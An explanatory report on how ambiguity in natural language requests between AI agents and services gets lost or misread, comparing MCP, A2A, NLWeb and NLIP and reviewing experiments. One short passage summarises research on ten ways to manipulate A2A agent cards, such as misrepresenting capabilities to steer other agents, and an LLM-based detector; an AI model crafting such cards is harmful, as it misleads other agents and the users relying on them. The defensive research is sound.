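# Ambiguity in natural language interfaces between AI agents and software services

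## What a natural language endpoint is and where meaning gets lost

Programs usually send each other requests in a fixed format. For example, an airline that sells seats through software publishes a typed schema, a machine-readable definition of the fields a request must have and the kind of value each may hold. To book a seat, a program sends a typed call, which fills in those fields, and the airline's server rejects the call if it does not match the schema.

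A natural language endpoint is an address where a service accepts requests written in ordinary language and interprets them itself. An exchange usually involves two AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps. The calling agent sends the request on the user's behalf, and the service agent, which runs on the service's side, reads it and acts on it.

A natural language endpoint is attractive because it is flexible. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) argues that fixed message structures make interfaces rigid and hard to extend or upgrade, whereas people deal with banks, shops and restaurants in one common language. But the service must work out what the sender meant, and it can get this wrong without anyone noticing.

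Four current projects matter for what follows. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets language models call a service's tools through typed schemas. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent delegate work to another without seeing its tools, memory or model, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026). The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a set of standards published by Ecma International (2025), makes ordinary language the main medium between agents and services. NLWeb, the subject of Microsoft's *Introducing NLWeb*, is an open project for asking a website questions in ordinary language. According to Cloudflare's *NLWeb* documentation, it does this by adding an address ending in "/ask".

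### One request in two forms

Suppose that on Saturday 5 December 2026 a user in Los Angeles tells an assistant: "Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday, nothing too expensive." If the airline offers only a typed interface, the calling agent has to turn the sentence into something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "arguments": {
    "origin_code": "LAX",
    "dest_code": "JFK",
    "date": "2026-12-08",
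    "max_price_usd": 400
  }
}
```

The server checks this call against its schema before any booking code runs. If the origin is required but missing, or if the date field contains the word "soon", the server returns an error to the calling agent. For example, the software development kit documentation for the Model Context Protocol describes a weather alert tool with a US state field that allows at most two characters. A call with "California" in that field fails, and the error text includes the field and the limit, so the model can correct the call and try again.

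At a natural language endpoint, the calling agent can send the user's sentence unchanged. There are no typed fields, so the service agent has to work out the origin, airport, date and price limit from the sentence or other available context. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello et al., 2025) describes almost the same case, in which the text of a well-formed message asks for a flight to New York for next Tuesday. The receiver may guess that this means JFK and the nearest Tuesday, ask for clarification, or reject the request as too ambiguous. The message format does not determine which of these happens.

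Whether a request is a typed call or a sentence, an agent has to turn "New York" into an airport code. Tying a phrase to a definite value or thing in this way is called grounding. In a typed call, the calling agent does the grounding, and it may have the user's calendar and past trips at hand. If the request is a sentence, the service agent may have to do it instead, using the airline's routes and fares but possibly very little information about the user.

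### What the sentence leaves open

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings. "New York" can mean JFK, LaGuardia or Newark airport. "Next Tuesday", said on Saturday 5 December, can mean 8 December or 15 December. In both cases there are only a few candidates, and the user could immediately pick one if asked.

"Nothing too expensive" poses a different problem, because it applies to a range of prices rather than a list and does not mark a point on that range. This is vagueness, which *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes as a question of where to set the boundary on a scale. Vagueness still allows several reasonable readings, so it is ambiguity in the broad sense, but it can be harder to resolve because the user may not have a boundary in mind. The paper studies "soft" descriptions, such as calling an essay original, and points out that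 people sometimes discover what they mean only after seeing how a system applies their words. Someone booking a flight may have no price limit until they see a $380 fare with a long layover next to a $520 nonstop, and if so, even a perfect reader could not recover the limit from the sentence.

Missing information is anything needed to act as intended that the request leaves out. The flight request has no origin. If the user never buys non-refundable fares, the request is also missing that rule. The missing origin is easy to notice because no flight can be booked without one, but the booking can go through without the rule, so its absence is much harder to notice. This rule is a constraint, a limit on what may be done in reaching a goal, and people often leave constraints unsaid because they seem obvious.

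Underspecification generally means both ambiguity and missing information in a task, although Fleming and colleagues use the term only for missing information. The two categories overlap. Fleming and colleagues list the airport among the details that "book a ticket to New York" leaves unstated, but later treat "New York" as an ambiguous value for the destination. Both descriptions are fair because the phrase has several readings and the airport field has no value. Holter and colleagues, citing the linguist Poesio, also acknowledge that ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification have no sharp boundaries between them.

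The distinction is still useful because it affects what a receiver needs to know to notice the gap. As Fleming and colleagues observe, a receiver can tell that a request states no airline preference without knowing which airlines are on offer. But it has to know that New York has more than one airport to see that "New York" needs narrowing down.

### Three readings between the user and the ticket

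The request gets interpreted three times on its way to becoming a ticket, and meaning can go missing each time.

**User to calling agent.** The calling agent may pass on the user's words or rewrite them. If it writes "one seat, LAX to JFK, 8 December, under $400", it has settled the origin, the airport, the date and the price limit. If the user meant the 15th, the service agent has no reason to question the date, because the request states it plainly. The rule about refundable fares can also get lost here. The user may have mentioned it months ago in a conversation the calling agent can no longer access, or may never have mentioned it.

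**Calling agent to service agent.** If the calling agent forwards the original sentence instead, the service agent receives the ambiguity without the context that could resolve it. The user's calendar might show a meeting in Manhattan on the 16th, which would point to the later Tuesday, but the service agent cannot see it. The interpretation also depends on which service agent reads the sentence. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language handoff as less stable than a typed interface because receiving models differ in their training, instructions, tools, memory and update history. In its healthcare triage example, one model interprets "prioritise urgent cases" in terms of symptom severity and another in terms of time. Two airlines' service agents could also interpret "too expensive" differently, with one comparing each fare to the usual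 price on the route and the other looking for the cheapest seat.

**Service agent to action.** Even after the service agent settles on a reading of the request, it has to convert that reading into values the booking system accepts. It might enter a $400 limit in a field for the base fare, which excludes taxes and bags. An overnight flight that leaves Los Angeles on Tuesday lands on Wednesday, so a "Tuesday flight" could be wrong for a user who needs to be in New York on Tuesday. The agent could also break the user's unstated rule against non-refundable fares without the user noticing until their plans change, because the cheapest fare under the limit may well be non-refundable and nothing in the request rules it out.

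A typed interface removes much of the guesswork from the middle reading, because "JFK" has only one meaning in the airline's code. It does not help the calling agent interpret the user, so if the agent picked the wrong Tuesday, the typed call will contain that wrong date.

### Wrong task or wrong execution

An interpretation error happens when the receiver mistakes the request for a different task, and an execution error happens when it understands the task but carries it out wrongly. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Who designed this building?", which asks for a person's name. Answering with a profession is an interpretation error, while naming the wrong person is an execution error.

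In the flight example, a service agent makes an interpretation error if it takes "next Tuesday" to mean 8 December and books that date. It makes an execution error if it correctly understands 15 December but selects the wrong line in the search results. The user may end up with the same useless ticket either way, but clearer wording or a question beforehand could have prevented only the interpretation error.

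A service agent can also misread a request and still return the right result, and the definitions that Yang and colleagues use explicitly allow for this. Suppose the user meant any New York airport, whichever was cheapest, but the service agent understood JFK only. If the cheapest flight that week lands at JFK, the ticket is right. The misreading shows up only on a later trip, when Newark is cheaper. A run of good bookings is therefore weaker evidence of good interpretation than it seems. Yang and colleagues test a model's choice of task and its execution in separate calls, as part of a formal model of the risk.

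### Why a misreading can come back as a success

An error message means that some check failed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers typed calls, divides errors into two groups. Protocol errors cover calls to a tool that does not exist, malformed requests and server faults. Tool execution errors cover problems such as a date in the wrong format, a value out of range or a breach of the service's business rules. The checks on a request compare it with something the service's developers wrote down in advance, which could not include what this particular user meant.

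A service agent that misreads "next Tuesday" as the 8th can still create a valid booking. The booking system accepts it, and the service agent reports success to the calling agent, which passes the report on to the user. In A2A, a finished task ends in one of four states: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Ghumare stresses that the calling agent never sees the other agent's internal plan, so "completed" means only that the service agent finished the task as it understood it. A task can also pause in a state that requests more input, but the service agent must first notice that something is unclear.

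Ecma International's account of NLIP includes an invented example of this. An agent registers with a directory service and describes itself in a sentence as idempotent, which means that repeating a request to it has no further effect. The directory's model misinterprets the sentence and stores "False" in the relevant field. The record is well formed and every field has a value, so the mistake is found only because the directory sends its interpretation back to the agent, which corrects it.

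Typed calls can carry wrong values too. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal that MCP has since adopted, describes a flight-booking tool that takes a departure date in day/month/year form. The schema can check only the format, so in August 2025 it would accept 12/12/2024, a date eight months in the past. Extra code on the server caught the error, but under MCP's rules at the time the model might never see the explanation. According to the proposal, the coding tool Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when users gave only a day and month or a relative date, and then repeated the same failing call three times. The proposal has the server return the reason for the error and the current date to the model, which can then correct the year.

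That fixes dates in the past, but it doesn't help with the flight to New York, because 8 December and 15 December 2026 are both correctly formatted future dates. The two-character limit on the state field has the same weakness. It rejects "California" but accepts "CO", the code for Colorado, from an agent that wanted California. Some typed fields barely restrict the value at all. The sample weather tool in the Model Context Protocol specification has a location field that accepts any string, and the sample call puts "New York" in it. That is probably good enough for a weather report, but in a booking tool, a field like that would be a small natural language endpoint inside a typed call.

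### Earlier agent languages and the shared vocabulary

Researchers ran into this problem long before language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, was a language for software agents to exchange information. Each message opens with a performative, a word that specifies the type of speech act, such as a question, an assertion or a command. In a sample message from *The KQML Language*, an agent asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. The performative is "ask-one", and the content is a short formal expression. Another field names the ontology, a vocabulary for some domain with definitions of its terms. Here the ontology is "NYSE-TICKS".

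KQML software processed the wrapper and ignored the content, except to find where the content began and ended. The receiver could be certain that the message was a question, but to know whether "price" meant, say, the last trade or the closing price, it relied on both sides attaching the same definitions to the name "NYSE-TICKS".

*KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) gives the example of a physicist and a car enthusiast who want to talk about "fast" cars but mean different things by velocity. It argues that translating between formal languages is not enough, because every knowledge base carries unstated assumptions about what its terms mean, and the two sides must share those as well. Even KQML's performatives, the message types such as ask and tell, lacked precise definitions, which *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*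 (Labrou and Finin) calls a long-standing problem. That paper defines them by what each agent must believe, know, want or intend before and after a message. These definitions specify what it means to ask or tell, but leave the meaning of the words inside the message to the ontology.

KQML's successor, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first organized effort to standardize communication across the wider agent community. FIPA-ACL kept the same division. In FIPA's message specification (2000), the performative is the only mandatory element, and senders may leave out the ontology where the agents already have a common understanding. An agent that does not recognize part of a message, or cannot process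 it, can reply "not-understood". But an agent that recognizes a word and attaches the wrong meaning to it will not send this reply, because it has not noticed a problem.

FIPA based its model of communication on the assumption that two agents wishing to converse already share an ontology, according to its companion specification on ontologies (2000). If they don't, a special ontology agent might find a common one or translate between the two. FIPA did not require platforms to have such an agent, and warned that both jobs are "in general very difficult and not always possible to realize". Fleming and colleagues conclude that the ontology field was only a label, with no mechanism for reconciling two different vocabularies.

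Language models make the missing agreement easier to overlook. A program with a fixed vocabulary could stop at a term outside it, but a model can nearly always produce some reading of "New York" or "too expensive". A natural language endpoint therefore has no such stopping point unless its designers add one.

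## What typed and natural language interfaces carry and check

An airline that wants bookings from AI agents has to decide which parts of a request its software will check and which parts a model will interpret. MCP, A2A, NLWeb and NLIP split that work differently. All four can send messages as JSON, a text format for named fields and values, and also contain some ordinary language.

### An MCP tool call

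An MCP server publishes a list of tools. The calling agent's model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in its fields. The airline's entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "Books one seat. Price limits apply to the base fare, before taxes and bags.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "origin_code": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{3}$" },
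      "dest_code": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{3}$" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" },
      "max_price_usd": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["origin_code", "dest_code", "date"]
  }
}
```

The part under "inputSchema" is the typed schema, and its pattern for airport codes allows exactly three capital letters. The description is prose for the model to read. Suppose the calling agent then sends this:

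```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_flight",
    "arguments": { "origin_code": "LAX", "dest_code": "JFK", "date": "2026-12-08" }
  }
}
```

The call is valid because the schema does not require a price limit. But it omits the user's request for "nothing too expensive", so the server may book any fare that day. The airline could make the price limit mandatory, but an agent with no figure from the user might then make one up so that the server accepts the call.

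A change to Model Context Protocol adopted in May 2026 lets schemas include rules that depend on several fields, so the airline can require a return date in any call for a round trip. A tool can also have a schema for its results. The server's results must match it, and the protocol recommends that the calling side check that they do. After a booking, the calling agent could then compare the date and price, returned as typed values, with the user's request.

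Much of the meaning is still in prose, such as the note that price limits exclude taxes and bags. Model Context Protocol's guidance on shopping carts also relies on prose. The server gives the model an identifier for a basket, and the guidance recommends stating the basket's lifetime in the tool's description, for example that it expires after 24 hours without activity. If the model overlooks this sentence, the first sign that the basket has expired will be an error.

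The model also depends on descriptions to choose a tool. If the airline offers both "book_flight" and "hold_fare", schema checks will not catch a valid call to the wrong one.

### An A2A message

In A2A, the calling agent usually starts by fetching an agent card, a JSON file at a fixed address on the service's domain. The card lists the service agent's skills. In Ghumare's sample card, each skill has a name, a description, tags, example requests and the kinds of input it accepts, such as text. Other agents read the card to decide whether to send work to the service, so Ghumare considers the example requests closer to marketing copy than to documentation.

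The message itself consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data:

```json
{
  "messageId": "7c2e",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday, nothing too expensive." },
    { "data": { "origin": "LAX", "cabin": "economy" } }
  ]
}
```

A2A software checks the protocol version and the state of the task in this exchange, but these checks do not involve the words in the text part. The calling agent has to give the protocol version in a header, and a service agent that does not support that version returns an error. A message to a finished task also produces an error, as does a status update from a service agent that has not yet opened a task.

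The data part gets less checking than the arguments of an MCP call. It has to be valid JSON, but the sample skill does not list the fields a request should have. The calling agent could write "from" instead of "origin", and the service agent would have to handle the mismatch. Two companies can agree on a stricter format. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents a place on the card to list protocol extensions, but both companies have to build support for the format in advance.

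Text and data can also contradict each other. If the data part gives 8 December and the service agent reads "next Tuesday" as the 15th, the protocol has no rule for choosing between them. Sander and colleagues classified nine agent protocols and found that all the agent-to-agent ones mix formats in this way, so such conflicts could be common. The airline could state in its card that the data part takes precedence, but a model would still have to interpret that statement.

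### NLWeb's "ask" method

NLWeb has a narrower job. NLWeb's documentation describes one core method, "ask", which puts a free-text question to a website and returns answers in the vocabulary of Schema.org. Schema.org is a shared set of names for things that web pages describe, such as products, recipes and flights, and many sites already label their pages with it. A request under the current specification, version 0.55, could look like this:

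```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "Which flights go to New York next Tuesday, nothing too expensive?",
    "site": "airline.example"
  },
  "prefer": { "mode": "list", "response_format": "conversational_search" },
  "meta": { "version": "0.55" }
}
```

The user's order has become a question, because "ask" is a method for questions. One of the results might be:

```json
{
  "@type": "Flight",
  "departureAirport": { "@type": "Airport", "iataCode": "LAX" },
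  "arrivalAirport": { "@type": "Airport", "iataCode": "EWR" },
  "departureTime": "2026-12-08T08:15:00-08:00"
}
```

The request is in free text, but the answer has named fields. If the service interpreted "next Tuesday" as 8 December, the calling agent can see this in the departure time and send a corrected request before anyone buys a ticket. The answer does not show which flights the service left out, however. If the service treated fares above $300 as "too expensive", it would omit a $380 flight, and the remaining results would not reveal the limit.

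Callers also cannot count on getting these fields. The specification recommends Schema.org types for results but does not require them, according to *NLWeb endpoint*, a guide from Lumar, a company that audits websites.

The protocol also doesn't specify how a site interprets the question, or whether it does. Agent Community's *NLWeb documentation answers* describes a working endpoint that rejects a question shorter than 2 characters or longer than 500, a site name other than its own, and a version other than 0.55. For valid requests, it searches the site's published documentation without using a language model. Another site could give the same request to a large model that adds outside knowledge, as Microsoft proposed when it launched NLWeb. The calling agent cannot tell from the format whether a site can interpret "nothing too expensive".

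Every NLWeb site is also an MCP server, so an agent can send it a question as a typed call. The call holds the query in a text field, and the service still has to interpret that text.

### An NLIP message

Of the four, NLIP relies most on language. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), the standard with the number ECMA-430, requires three fields in every message. The format field gives the general kind of content, such as text, structured data or a location. The subformat narrows this down, for example to the language of a text, and the content field holds the content itself. A sender can attach further submessages with the same three fields and an optional label:

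```json
{
  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "English",
  "content": "Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday, nothing too expensive.",
  "submessages": [
    {
      "label": "origin",
      "format": "location",
      "subformat": "text",
      "content": "Los Angeles"
    }
  ]
}
```

The submessage supplies the origin the user left out. But the sender made up the label "origin". The standard allows any string as a label, so the receiving model has to work out that Los Angeles is the departure city and not, say, the user's billing address.

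Every NLIP endpoint must accept English text, which gives any two agents at least one format in common, but the standard does not set a level of comprehension. Its conformance rules cover the structure of messages, the connection that carries them and the choice of a security profile, so an endpoint could conform even if it misread every sentence.

NLIP's central design claim is that the two sides do not need to share a schema. Most protocols fix the structure of the data in transit, so both sides must use it. Under NLIP, each side uses a model to translate the text into its own internal structure. Ecma International gives the example of a program that announces in a sentence that it is running locally on port 8000. One side stores this as two fields, a host and a port, and the other stores it as a single address, "localhost:8000". Similarly, one airline could store "New York" as the city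 code NYC and another as JFK, without either needing to know the other's format.

Ecma International compares this translation to the standard functions that convert numbers between a computer's own byte order and the network's. The comparison overstates how reliable the translation is, because byte-order conversion is exact and reversible. The sentence about port 8000 translates almost as reliably because it has essentially one reading. But "New York" can be read in more than one way, so the two airlines could sell different tickets in response to the same words.

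### The case for language as the contract

The main practical argument for natural language interfaces is that a client needs no special code for each service. Ecma International points out that people end up with so many apps because every business server now has its own protocol. With NLIP, a single application could call a taxi in any city or deal with any bank.

This argument works well against older web interfaces, where a programmer writes code for each service. It is weaker against MCP, because an MCP client can fetch the tool list at run time and also needs no airline-specific code. The main advantages of natural language over MCP are that the service doesn't have to define every field and that users can make requests nobody planned for. A user can write "I'd rather not fly overnight" whether or not the airline has a field for it.

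Language also tolerates differences between versions that can break a typed interface. Version 1.0 of A2A replaced the card's single web address with a list and removed a field that gave the type of each part, and an earlier release had already renamed the card's file. The sentence about the flight would have needed no changes, but an older client that contacts an agent running only version 1.0 gets an error until the agent's operator adds support for the old version. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong at the level of fields.

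Ecma International illustrates this tolerance with a second case from its directory example, in which the registering agent has no field for whether repeating a request is harmless. The directory asks about it in a sentence, and when the agent replies that it cannot interpret the question, the directory records "False". Neither side needs an upgrade, but the directory has recorded a failure to understand as a "no". "False" is the cautious answer here, because other agents will then avoid repeating their requests. If the question had been whether a passenger needs a visa, defaulting to "False" would have been dangerous.

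### The case against it

Both sides can read a typed schema and see when a field changes. With a natural language interface, the meaning of a request depends on how the receiving model currently interprets it. If an airline rewrites its service agent's prompt or switches to a newer model, the agent may start interpreting "next Tuesday" as a different date. The calling agent gets no warning, because the address and message format stay the same.

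Services publish version numbers, but these usually don't cover how an agent interprets a sentence. A2A's header gives the version of the protocol. Pixeltable, a software company with an NLWeb endpoint, numbers its interface and promises to announce breaking changes in advance. Website Spec's *A2A agent cards* calls the card a contract and advises treating changes to a skill's identifier or the agent's address or capabilities as breaking. A service agent could start to interpret "too expensive" differently without changing any of these. The airline could issue a new version number whenever it changes its model or prompt. Callers would then know that something had changed, but not which of their sentences it affected.

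MCP has a milder form of the same problem. The model relies on tool descriptions, but a server may change its tools, and tool definitions have no version field. *Normalized API for AI Agents Calling Tools (N-ACT)* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), a proposal to the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), would give every tool a version number. The server would not be allowed to change any part of that version's definition, including its prose. A new version could only add optional inputs or extra outputs. Callers could keep using the old one, so a company that had tested its agent against version 3 of a booking tool could stay on that version.

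N-ACT also limits the inputs a model has to produce to strings, whole numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, with no nested structures. Rosenberg and White argue that a model should never do what ordinary software can do better. Their example is the US National Weather Service, whose interface gives forecasts for squares on a map grid. They would have the provider offer a tool that takes a city and looks up the coordinates in code, so that the model never handles them. By the same logic, an airline could accept "NYC" as a destination and have its software search all three airports, so that no model would have to guess which one the user meant.

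The N-ACT proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no formal standing that expires after at most six months. This version expired on 22 April 2026. N-ACT would not remove free text, since its sample weather tool still takes the city as a string.

Attackers can also exploit the prose in a contract. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes ten ways to manipulate an A2A agent card, including misrepresenting what an agent can do and steering other agents towards choosing it. A correctly formatted card can still be misleading, so the paper's defence supplements the usual format checks with a language model that reads the card. The best model caught 97.0% of the attacks the researchers had planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. Attackers who know about the defence might evade it more often.

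Finally, natural language takes more computation to process, because a model has to read every message. Sander and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Marro and colleagues that no protocol can maximise versatility, efficiency and ease of adoption at once, and they expect several protocols to coexist in layers. For the airline, these arguments favour using natural language for searching, where a misreading leads to one more question, and a typed call for the purchase. Experiments that compare the two kinds of interface test that division better than the arguments alone.

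### Where each protocol stands in late 2026

MCP is the most widely used of the four by the available counts, and its current specification dates from 28 July 2026. It had 10,000 deployed servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits by November 2025, according to *AI Agents Built by Different Teams Can Finally Work Together*. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (Dubach, 2026) gives the same figures but dates them to before A2A's launch in April 2025. MCP was about five months old then, so the later date is more plausible. Automated systems also download these kits, so the number of developers is much smaller than 97 million.

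A2A has many backers but little visible use. Its specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. More than 150 organizations support it, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports that companies are using it in production. But *We Have All the Cards* found only 310 public agent cards after probing 36.1 million internet domains. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends the protocol and notes that many agent frameworks support it, but describes its use as low.

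The scan would have missed agents inside company networks and cards that clients get from a private registry. Reports of low use are therefore right about the open web but may be wrong about large companies, where the main evidence of use comes from the foundation that promotes the protocol.

Reports that NLWeb has stalled are largely correct. Lumar found 65 open issues and no substantive change to the project since June 2026, and the main code has never had a tagged release. Lumar lists only two adopters in production, O'Reilly Media and Tripadvisor, both of which were on Microsoft's original list of partners from May 2025. Tripadvisor uses NLWeb behind its own interface, without a public "ask" address. Still, some smaller sites run live endpoints, and Cloudflare updated its NLWeb deployment instructions in August 2026.

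Ecma's members adopted NLIP as a standard in December 2025, along with companion standards for transport and security, but there is little sign of its use. Ecma International's 2026 presentation describes possible uses but does not name a service that runs it. The first edition also refers to a field it never defines. Ecma International defines a message-type field with the reserved value "control", but a later clause describes how endpoints should respond when a separate "control field" is set to true.

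Some of the companies that backed NLWeb are also working on typed interfaces. WebMCP, a proposal separate from MCP despite the name, lets a web page offer typed functions to an agent in the user's browser. Weiss (2026), in *Why WebMCP matters*, reports that Shopify, one of NLWeb's launch partners, has shipped WebMCP tools for its online stores and that ChatGPT's desktop app supports them. He worked on Shopify's tools, so he has an interest in their success. WebMCP is not yet a standard. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, describes it as a draft that keeps changing, and notes that Microsoft co-authored it but has left it off by default in its own browser.

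## How typed and natural language interfaces compare in experiments

The closest thing to a direct comparison of typed and natural language interfaces is *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), from the University of Mannheim. It compares the results of AI agents shopping through four kinds of interface. The experiment used four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers from real websites, and 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest new white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage.

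The agents reached the shops in different ways:

- The HTML agent used the shops' ordinary web pages, clicking links and filling in forms.
- The RAG agent (short for retrieval-augmented generation) searched a single index of text from all four shops' pages.
- The MCP agent called each shop's own functions, which differed in their names, parameters and result formats.
- The NLWeb agent sent each shop a question in ordinary language and received results in the Schema.org vocabulary.

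Steiner and colleagues ran each agent with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For searches, they compared the products an agent returned with a fixed list of correct ones. Their main score, F1, combines the share of returned products that were correct with the share of correct products that the agent found, and its maximum is 1. The table gives averages over the four models.

| | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
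|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all tasks | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| F1, specific searches (23 tasks) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1, vague searches (19 tasks) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| F1, cheapest-product searches (26 tasks) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| F1, cart and checkout (15 tasks) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 47,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.52 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.10 |

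(The group sizes that Steiner and colleagues give add up to 83 tasks, not 91.)

Browsing ordinary web pages was clearly the worst option overall, and it took about five minutes per task, against about one minute for the others. MCP and NLWeb performed almost equally well overall. Their largest gap in accuracy was on vague searches, such as a request for compact keyboards suited to working remotely with a laptop. NLWeb scored higher than MCP on these searches with all four models, by 0.14 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.02 with Claude Sonnet 4. The average gap was 0.07, which equals little more than one of the 19 tasks. The choice of model mattered more, since MCP's score on these searches ranged from 0.46 with GPT-4.1 to 0.73 with GPT-5 mini.

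On cart and checkout tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did equally well through NLWeb and MCP. GPT-4.1 did better through NLWeb, and GPT-5 mini did better through MCP. When agents failed, they had usually picked the wrong version of a product. They rarely made mistakes in the cart and checkout steps themselves.

NLWeb used about half as many tokens as MCP. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The saving also depended on the model. In the breakdown by model, which has somewhat lower averages, Claude Sonnet 4 used about 232,000 tokens per task through MCP and 46,000 through NLWeb, while GPT-4.1 used about 30,000 through either.

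Steiner and colleagues also examined 729 products that agents running on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 had wrongly included. About a quarter of these products were roughly right but broke a specific requirement. For example, an agent might return a kit of several memory sticks when the task asked for a single stick of the same total capacity. Agents also sometimes read "more than" or "less than" as "equal to". Typed calls did not prevent such mistakes, because the calling agent still had to decide which products fitted the request.

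### What the Mannheim design cannot show

The MCP and NLWeb shops used the same kind of search engine, so NLWeb's lead on vague searches does not show that services understand vague requests better when they arrive in ordinary language. The engine turns text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for products whose numbers are close to those of the query. Steiner and colleagues describe an NLWeb shop as answering a question by running this search. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about service agents that read a sentence and decide what the sender meant.

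The interfaces also differed in how they returned results. All four NLWeb shops used one shared vocabulary, while each MCP shop had its own format. A shared format might help an agent compare prices across four shops regardless of how it phrased the query. MCP shops could also agree on a shared format, and repeating the experiment with one would show how much of the gap remained.

For purchases, the two interfaces were essentially the same because the NLWeb agent added products to the cart and checked out through typed MCP tools. Its score of 0.91 therefore measures typed purchasing. No agent in the study bought anything by sending a shop a natural language request such as "Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday".

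Finally, even the vague tasks had a fixed list of correct answers, but a phrase like "nothing too expensive" has no such list. The agents in the Mannheim experiment had to guess which answers the benchmark's designers counted as correct. This is easier to score, but it is only part of the problem of ambiguity.

### Choosing tools in words or in JSON

A separate group of experiments tests whether a model picks tools more accurately when it writes its choice in words or in JSON. These experiments concern the format of the model's output, so they are not evidence for natural language endpoints. The service may receive a different format, because the harness, the software that runs the model's tools, can translate the output. For example, a model can write "hold the fare: yes" and the harness can turn this into a typed call. A model can also produce a valid typed call whose only field contains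 a sentence for the service to interpret, as happens when an agent queries an NLWeb site through MCP.

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had models go through a list of tools and write YES or NO next to each one. Ordinary code then read the list and ran the chosen tools. For a customer asking a music venue about upcoming concerts and student prices, a shortened version of the model's output might look like this:

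```text
Thinking: The customer wants to know what is on and whether students pay less.
List of upcoming events - YES
Available discounts - YES
Past purchases - NO
Talk to a human - NO
Assessment finished.
```

Johnson and colleagues compared tool selection in natural language with each model's built-in JSON tool calling, using 10 models and 6,400 trials. Half the trials concerned a music venue, with seven tools, and half concerned a mental health assistant, with eight. Each setting had 16 invented user messages, and a trial counted as correct only if the model picked exactly the right set of tools. Accuracy was 69.1% with JSON and 87.5% with natural language, a gain of 18.4 percentage points. Open-weight models gained 26.1 points on average, and closed models gained 10.6. Natural language also used 31% fewer tokens. To test whether the gain depended on the exact wording, the researchers had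 another model reword the prompts and tool descriptions, and the gain shrank to 15.4 points.

However, besides replacing JSON with words, the method gives tool selection its own model call and makes the model consider every tool. Johnson and colleagues list both changes among the possible explanations for the gain. A JSON form with a true-or-false field for each tool would also make a model consider all of them, so part of the gain may not come from using ordinary language.

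### The replication

Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, rebuilt the experiment from its published description and ran it on 14 models. Accuracy was again higher with natural language, at 62.3% compared with 47.4% for JSON. But the results for individual models often differed sharply from those in the original study. The table shows accuracy for seven models that both studies tested.

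| Model | Original, JSON | Original, words | Replication, JSON | Replication, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano | 72% | 82% | 59% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 19% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 68% | 67% |

In the replication, Kimi K2's gain of 50 points disappeared, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with JSON, although the data for Gemini are incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4's score with JSON fell from 85% to 19% on what should have been the same task. A drop that large probably has more to do with the software connecting the model to the test than with JSON itself. Somma and colleagues also suggest this software as a possible cause.

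Somma and colleagues present reliability as the main benefit of natural language, because JSON produced 755 errors and natural language produced 51. But 627 of the JSON errors came from two models, Qwen3-VL and Mistral 7B, which has no built-in tool calling. Without those two models, the count is 128 against 51, and the average gain in accuracy across the other twelve falls to about 8.5 points. They also write that natural language keeps error rates lower even for models such as GPT-5, where accuracy is nearly equal, but their results list no errors for GPT-5 with either method.

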